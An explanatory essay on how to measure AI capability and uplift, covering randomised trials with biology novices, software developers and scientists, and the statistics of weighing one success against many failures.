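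The word "uplift" also implies an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label partly for that reason. One of the trials below measured a loss.

### Leaving it to chance

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to work with or without the model. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in other ways, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Comparing scientists who choose to use AI with those who don't wouldn't measure uplift, because the users may be younger, better funded or more productive anyway.

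The control group works without the model, and its conditions determine what the trial measures. If its members had only a textbook, the trial would mostly measure the value of looking things up, so researchers usually give both groups internet access. But keeping the control group from using AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours.

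Researchers should also choose one primary outcome before they start. If they test a useless model on ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and they could report only that one.

Randomised trials also need enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes more than 400 in each group, because the number of successes or failures matters as well as the number of participants. A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients but couldn't establish whether a model helped clinicians avoid treatment failures. Only about 2% of the patients in each group had a treatment failure. After adjustment, the odds of failure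 with the model were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants had to work out for themselves how to do five molecular biology tasks. Three were core tasks, chosen because they model skills that biosecurity researchers worry about.

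Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course on using models. The researchers registered the primary outcome, completing all three core tasks, in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Only four people in the control group later said they had occasionally used AI tools.

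The results by task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain account by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Succeeded with models and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Core: work with cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: work with DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: work with a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
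| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded on the primary outcome, as did five of the 76 without. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

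### Nine completions

The interval is so wide because only nine people completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. If the models really raised the success rate from 5% to 8%, a useful improvement, the group with models would still have no more completions than the other group in about 27% of trials this size.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial found no significant difference, but this doesn't establish that models don't help.

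The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79, because the model also uses results from people who completed only one or two tasks. This approach is sensible, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded. The evidence points towards a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

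They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four.

These models did very well on written biology tests, but they often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, which partly explains why they didn't help more. Novices may not have known enough to spot these errors. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the people who used the models most were not clearly more successful at the cell task, so telling participants to use them more might not have changed much.

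Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

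| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, mainly because they overestimated how often beginners would succeed. Their two medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. The post-hoc estimate for the core tasks is 1.32, so the virologists may have been closer on uplift. With so few virologists and completions, this is only a reason not to dismiss their judgement altogether.

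### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's trial with software developers gives more direct evidence on whether people can tell how much a model helps them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

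The researchers measured the change in the time a task took:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The measured time increased by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

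The developers were reasonably good at forecasting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But a developer who finished a task with AI couldn't see how long it would have taken without it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for less time. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

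An expert tester who says that a model would save researchers time is making the same sort of estimate, usually after much less use. The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, though not that such estimates are always too high.

The slowdown is harder to generalise. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had knowledge of the code that wasn't available to the AI. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also had only 16 developers, and the size of the effect depends on the analysis. The raw average times differ by 34%, but the difference falls to 19% after adjusting for the slightly greater difficulty of the tasks done with AI.

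### The slowdown is out of date

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

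Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither rules out a small slowdown. METR itself considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

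Holding back tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI would save 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back 40 of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will show a saving of only about 8% on the remaining 60.

One developer also completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took. METR concludes that developers were probably saving more time in early 2026 than a year before and that its estimate is likely too low, but that the data are very weak evidence of the size of the saving. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of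 about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high estimate.

People's own estimates of the gain from AI are much larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and getting between 1.4 and 2 times as much value from their work. Respondents also recalled getting 1.3 times as much value in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, and a gain in value isn't the same as a gain in speed, so both results could be right. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between people's estimates and the measured results in the first trial.

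### Trials with working scientists

A research institute would be more interested in working scientists than in novices or programmers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial with working scientists. The team took 31,020 manuscripts that researchers had posted online in the first half of 2024 and chose about half at random. They emailed the researchers who had written the chosen manuscripts a link to AI-written feedback on their paper, and sent the other researchers nothing.

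Authors who got the email posted 12.55% more revisions over the next month. Few authors revise a paper in a given month, so this amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The trial was large enough for this small effect to be statistically significant, whereas the laboratory trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The increase in revisions was larger, at 19.9%, for papers whose contacted authors all worked in countries where English isn't an official language.

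This is good evidence that the emails prompted some scientists to revise their papers, but not that the papers improved. The control group got no email, so some authors may have responded to the reminder rather than the advice. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation. The average also includes authors who never opened the feedback, so the effect on those who read it may be larger.

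Smaller studies can look more closely at research work, but they often lack a proper control group. *Dr. Claw* (2026), for example, tested a software workspace for AI-assisted research with seven PhD researchers. The software recorded how long they took when using it, but they estimated their times without AI from memory. Such estimates are a weak basis for comparison, since developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. *Dr. Claw* also describes its statistics as exploratory.

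A more informative trial is planned or under way. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) will give an AI research tool to a random half of a group of PhD students and junior economists. They will count publication milestones, such as journals' invitations to revise a paper, which reflect research quality much more closely than the number of revisions does. But according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, participants will use the tool for 24 to 26 months. The researchers registered the trial in January 2026, so they can't have full results before 2028.

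### Out of date by publication

By then the tool may be largely out of date. The laboratory trial had the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-5 became available in the trial's seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in its eighth, and participants could use both, so "access to models" meant something different at the end than at the start. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties from interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials. Users' skill with AI also changes, and so does what people can do without it. Researchers can use the same version of the model throughout, but then they are testing an older model by the end.

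A trial can still be useful after its models are obsolete if it shows whether cheaper tests predict real benefit. In a February post, METR (2026) proposes running trials about every six months for this purpose and relying on benchmarks in between. The author, who helped run the laboratory trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In that trial, novices with o3 and other leading models showed no clear gain on the full set of core tasks. This result is a reason not to treat the benchmark as a measure of uplift, even after o3 is obsolete.

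The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. The trial also took four people more than a year, and METR considers a shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than cost.

However, showing that a benchmark predicts uplift, even with a series of trials, is harder than showing with a single trial that it doesn't. Researchers would need to see uplift rise with benchmark scores, which could take a long time at two trials a year when intervals are as wide as 0.74 to 2.62. After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A trial with 153 people couldn't reliably distinguish those rates.

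Future trials could do better by choosing a primary outcome that about half the participants reach, such as an intermediate step, although this would give less evidence about who can finish the whole task. They could also give an older model to one group and a newer model to another. METR notes that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place, but each extra group needs enough people of its own.

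Waiting for a trial also makes sense only when a developer can respond to the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards six months later, but it can't take back model weights it has released for anyone to download.

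## Weighing one success against many failures

A company deciding whether to release a model's weights next month can't wait for a randomised trial. It might have one published success and one specialist's report of twenty failures, and must decide how much weight to give each. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

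Suppose a model's success rate on some task is either 5% or 0.1%. A team planned a single attempt, would have reported the result either way, and saw the model succeed. That success is 50 times as likely at the higher rate (0.05/0.001 = 50), so it favours the 5% hypothesis by 50 to 1.

Most published successes come without a count of the failures. Suppose a company announces that its model has done a task, and discloses that it made 1,000 attempts but not how many succeeded. If the model's success rate is 5% per attempt, at least one success is practically certain (1 − 0.95^1000). If the rate is 0.1%, at least one success is still likely (1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%). The announcement is therefore only about 1.6 times (1/0.63) as likely at a 5% success rate as at 0.1%.

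The probability of the specialist's twenty failures is 0.95^20 = 36% if p is 5%, and 0.999^20 = 98% if p is 0.1%. The failures therefore favour the lower rate by 0.98/0.36, or about 2.7 to 1.

| Attempts | "At least one succeeded" favours 5% by | "All failed" favours 0.1% by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 10 | 40 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 20 | 32 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 to 1 | about 150 to 1 |
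| 1,000 | 1.6 to 1 | over 10^21 to 1 |

As the number of attempts grows, a success becomes less informative and total failure becomes more informative. A company that runs huge searches and publishes only the ones that work is therefore withholding its most informative results.

Knowing the exact number of successes would help even more. If p were 5%, we would expect about 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, so a report of exactly one would be overwhelming evidence for 0.1%. The company's announcement of "a success", without the count, would have been slight evidence for 5%.

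Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the planned success and the twenty failures together favour 5% by 50/2.7, or about 18 to 1. It would take 78 failures to cancel the one success. A success outweighs a failure this heavily only because both of the rates being compared are low. If a laboratory is deciding whether a tool is 99.9% reliable or only 95%, a single failure favours 95% by 50 to 1, and each success barely changes the odds.

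The conclusion also depends on the odds the company started with. Suppose it initially thought 0.1% was ten times as likely as 5%. After the planned success, it should think 5% is five times as likely as 0.1%. After the announcement from 1,000 attempts, it should still think 0.1% is about six times as likely as 5%. Two people who accept the same evidence can therefore reach different conclusions if they started with different odds.

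These figures assume that every reported success is real. If the check wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, the chance of a reported success in one attempt is 5.95% on the first hypothesis and about 1.1% on the second. The ratio falls from 50 to 5.4 because, when real successes are rare, even a small error rate in the check greatly weakens the evidence that a reported success provides.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recommends a central repository where researchers would register every AI-generated hypothesis in advance. Some announced results would then be closer to planned attempts. This wouldn't entirely fix the problem, because a team could register one hypothesis and then run its system on it 500 times.

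### One find and ten misses

Anthropic's agents found the enzyme system ART in one search and missed it in ten more. If the ten had the same brief and budget as the original, we can use them to estimate how often such a search finds ART.

The obvious estimate is 0 out of 10, but p can't be zero, because the original search succeeded. A more useful figure is the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with ten failures. The usual convention is to find the value at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

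(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

Ten failures in ten repeats give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26% on the true success rate. If the true rate were higher than that, all ten repeats would miss ART less than 5% of the time. The upper bound falls to 14% after 20 failures with no successes, and to 3% after 100. For larger numbers of attempts like these, three divided by the number of failures is a close approximation.

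The ten failed repeats make it unlikely that a search like this finds ART half the time, but they can't distinguish a success rate of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 1,000. They favour the lower rate by only 1.7 to 1.

The ten repeats alone give an unbiased estimate of the agents' success rate. Adding the original search would give one success in eleven, or 9%, but the team repeated that search because of what it had found. If the agents had missed ART, nobody would have known to look for it, and there would have been no repeats. The original search was therefore bound to be a success, whatever the true success rate. If that rate were 1%, the pooled estimate would average (1 + 10 × 0.01)/11, or 10%, while the repeats alone would average the correct 1%. The original search still shows that the agents can find ART, which the repeats alone don't.

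A low rate of finding ART is also compatible with a high rate of discovery. If the database contained 50 oddities as interesting as ART, and each search had an independent 2% chance of finding each one, a search would find at least one 64% of the time. Yet if a team took the oddity its first search found and repeated the search ten times, all ten repeats would miss that oddity 82% of the time. I don't know how many such oddities there are, and the number could well be small. A biologist who wants new enzymes should ask how many of the ten repeats found anything comparable, since some may have done so even if none found ART.

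### Twenty failures with one cause

Multiplying probabilities in this way requires the attempts to be independent, but failures often have a common cause. Suppose a model would succeed half the time with the right tool but always fails without it, and a tester who doesn't know about the tool tries twenty times without it. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the probability of twenty failures would be about one in a million. Without the tool, all twenty were certain, so the tester has learned only that this set-up doesn't work.

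Testers can allow for this if they can roughly estimate the chance of a shared fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something in the set-up makes success impossible. A model that can't do the task will fail every attempt, but the possible fault means that a model that would otherwise succeed half the time also has at least a 20% chance of failing every attempt. However many failures there are, they can therefore never favour "it can't" over "it can" by more than 1/0.2, or 5 to 1. The first five failures already give a ratio of 4.4 to 1, and the other fifteen raise it only to about 5 to 1.

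A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information correlated attempts contain:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for attempts that always succeed or fail together. Twenty attempts are equivalent to one independent attempt when ρ = 1, and to only about seven even when ρ = 0.1.

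Luebbert reports that in tests with the virus database, agents returned too few sequences when they failed to retrieve large result sets and too many when they applied filters wrongly. The biggest errors came with influenza A, HIV-1 and SARS-CoV-2, which have very large numbers of records. A virologist who tried twenty queries about influenza might see all twenty fail and learn only that downloads stop partway. The team attributes most of the variation to the database and the ways of accessing it.

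The failures didn't look alike, though. In one example, an agent retrieved Ebola sequences in three separate runs, and the team used each set to map mutations in the parts of a viral protein that antibody treatments attach to. The first set gave a nearly correct map, the second missed most of the mutated sites, and the third highlighted different ones. The agent had no dependable way to get the data in any of the runs, but someone comparing the three maps might assume the mistakes were unrelated.

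Trying several models doesn't guarantee independent results either. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and the answers converged on similar ideas. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards the consensus. Whatever the cause, if all 12 models miss an unusual explanation, that is much weaker evidence than 12 independent misses would be. Adding a second model as a critic may not help, because a critic can only choose among ideas that have already been generated.

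A single failure is even harder to interpret. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the output may have been unstable, the question ambiguous, or the marking software unable to read the answer. The paper recommends looking for consistent failure across groups of similar tasks. This deals with problems that affect only one question, but similar tasks often need the same tool, so a whole group can fail for a reason that has little to do with the model.

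Chemists handle this with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the equipment works. A tester can do the same by including an easy task that needs the same tools, files and permissions as the hard one. If the model fails the easy task too, the tester should fix the set-up before counting any results. If it passes, the chance of a shared fault might fall from 20% to 2%, and the strongest evidence that failures could provide against the model would rise from 5:1 to 50:1. Adding the easy task is therefore much more useful than making another twenty attempts at the hard one.

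### What it costs to find the success

A model that succeeds 1% of the time can be very useful or almost worthless, depending on how hard it is to recognise the successes. It takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success, and someone has to pay for both the run and the check each time:

cost of a confirmed result = (run cost + checking cost) / p

Suppose p is 1% and each run costs $10. If a $5 automatic check can identify correct outputs, a confirmed result costs on average ($10 + $5)/0.01 = $1,500. If an expert needs four hours to check each output, a confirmed result costs on average $1,000 in runs and takes 400 hours of the expert's time.

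Spending those 400 hours only makes sense if the expert would need longer without the model. For someone who could do the task unaided in 100 hours, the model saves time only if p is above 4/100, or 4%, even if the runs are free. An expert who calls a model below that rate useless is right about their own work, and a mathematician with an automatic proof checker is also right to find the same success rate impressive.

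Bisht and colleagues explain why autonomous discovery is more tractable in mathematics than in natural science by comparing how long checks take. A proof assistant accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. A computer simulation of a new material takes hours and gives only an indirect measure of whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months, and a scientist then has to interpret the result. If each attempt at synthesis took two months, a 1% success rate would mean almost 17 years of laboratory work per success, unless the laboratory could run many attempts at once.

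Protein design falls somewhere in between. Anthropic says that designing binders for a target has historically taken a specialist weeks or months. About 27% of Claude's designs bound their targets in the laboratory, so the companies that tested them made fewer than four designs, on average, for each binder. They could also test many designs at once. A low hit rate would have mattered much more if each test had taken a chemist a month.

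An automatic test before the expert's check can save most of the expert's time. Suppose the test passes every correct output and one wrong output in ten. Of 100 outputs, about 11 would reach the expert, who would spend 44 hours checking them instead of 400 hours checking them all. If the test also rejected half the correct outputs, the team would need about 200 runs per success, but the expert would spend only about 83 hours.

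The formula assumes that the final check makes no mistakes. If 1% of outputs are correct (p = 1%) and the check wrongly passes 1% of bad ones, about half of the "confirmed" results would be wrong. At p = 0.1%, about ten out of eleven would be. A laboratory that can't improve its check needs a model or set-up with a higher p.

Each search can also require a lot of computation. SMARTmania reports that the original enzyme search used more than 210 million tokens, the pieces of text that models process. If such a search found ART 5% of the time, it would take 20 searches on average to find it, using over 4 billion tokens. Hindustan Times reports the company's claim that the search did work that would take an expert weeks or months. That comparison looks less favourable if the expert's work should be compared with 20 searches, although the other 19 might find something else.

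### What it means to have an ability

Even people who agree on a model's success rate at a task can disagree about whether it can do the task. On the most generous view, one genuine success is enough, because it sets a lower bound on ability. If a system has proved an open conjecture, later failures don't change the fact that it can do so. This is a good answer to anyone who says that a model can't prove one. The weakness of this view is that a system whose output varies randomly will sometimes succeed by luck.

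*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, uses a threshold to rule out lucky guesses. It counts a task as within a model's capability only when the model's chance of success is above a chosen level. It divides the remaining tasks into those where the chance is effectively zero and unstable ones in between. This is sensible, but no single threshold suits every task. A model that gets 25% on questions with four options may know nothing. But a model that produces a long proof that passes a computer's check even 1% of the time must have some relevant ability, because random text would almost never pass.

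A stricter view is that science requires reliability and sound reasoning as well as correct answers. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often ignored evidence, and it would be odd to call that good science even when the answer was right. Bisht and colleagues accept that current systems are useful co-scientists but argue that they aren't built for autonomous discovery. They point out that people still specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success in the well-known successes. They also argue that models learn mostly from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down.

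Human scientists also reach good ideas through bad reasoning, and nobody minds once an experiment confirms the idea. I think the same standard works for models when the check is decisive. If a computer has verified a proof, nobody needs to know how the model came up with it. But when a synthesis takes six months, the laboratory has to choose which proposal to try before it has a result, so it must rely mostly on the quality of the reasoning.

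Bisht and colleagues also argue that better harnesses won't be enough. They cite a finding by Ríos-García and colleagues that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, compared with 1.5% for the harness. This can be true even though one program raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 76 points in the virus database tests, because an analysis of variation can only measure the effect of things that varied. If every harness in a study lacks the same crucial tool, its absence can't explain differences between them, however many failures it causes.

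In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A language model "tries" in this sense when somebody has properly set it to the task, whether or not it has intentions. On this account, neither a refusal nor twenty failures with a bad prompt would show that a model lacks the capability. One success in a thousand well-prepared attempts isn't reliable enough to show that it has the capability.

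This fits how careful testers already work, but they still have to decide how much reliability is enough and when elicitation becomes leakage.

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the language. Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that comparisons between people and machines should allow for the different constraints on each. If a test gives a chemist a notebook but gives a model no space to write out its working, the difference in their scores may be due to the notebook rather than to competence.

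Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). They warn against assuming that a failure shows a lack of competence when something incidental, such as an awkward question format, may have caused it. They also warn against dismissing a success because the model used a method that people wouldn't.

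A model's defenders can explain away any failure as a problem of performance. They should have to name the obstacle, remove it, and give up the explanation if the score doesn't rise. When Nasri and colleagues gave the agents a way to retrieve the sequences, the score rose from 17%, which supported that explanation. Critics who attribute a success to memory or a shortcut should meet the same standard. They can test their claim on a new problem where neither would help.

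### Matching the evidence to the decision

A safety assessor should take the generous view seriously and investigate even a single confirmed success. Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding, a malicious user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

It takes many failures to reassure an assessor. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent failures in a row, which no expert will check by hand, and 3,000 failures from one set-up could still share a cause. After a few hundred failures, effort is probably better spent on positive controls and different set-ups. The assessor should also ask whether a malicious user could recognise the one good output among a thousand. If recognising it takes a specialist months of work, the main concern is misuse by specialists.

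For a laboratory buying a tool, the best evidence is a trial on its own recent tasks, with the harness, prompts and staff it will actually use. The laboratory should record the money spent on runs and the hours staff work checking results, then compare the cost per confirmed result with what it pays now. A vendor's best result is useful mainly as a reason to run the trial. Even if a tool succeeds 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could be as low as 86%, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound after twenty failures. To show that the tool is at least 99% reliable, the laboratory would need 299 successes in a row. Most laboratories will have to accept weaker evidence and keep checking the output.

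Forecasters care less about a model's exact success rate than about how quickly the rate is changing. A first success matters to them even if the rate is only 1%, because if it rises to 10%, each confirmed result will take a tenth as many attempts on average. But they can easily mistake luck for progress. If an old model and a new one both have a 5% success rate and each gets twenty attempts, there is a 23% chance that the old one fails every time and the new one succeeds at least once.

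The best evidence for a forecaster is a fixed set of tasks that testers run on each new model, with the same budget and every failure recorded. Rerunning the old model in the newest harness also helps, because otherwise the forecaster may credit the new model with progress that came from a better tool, such as the program for retrieving virus sequences.
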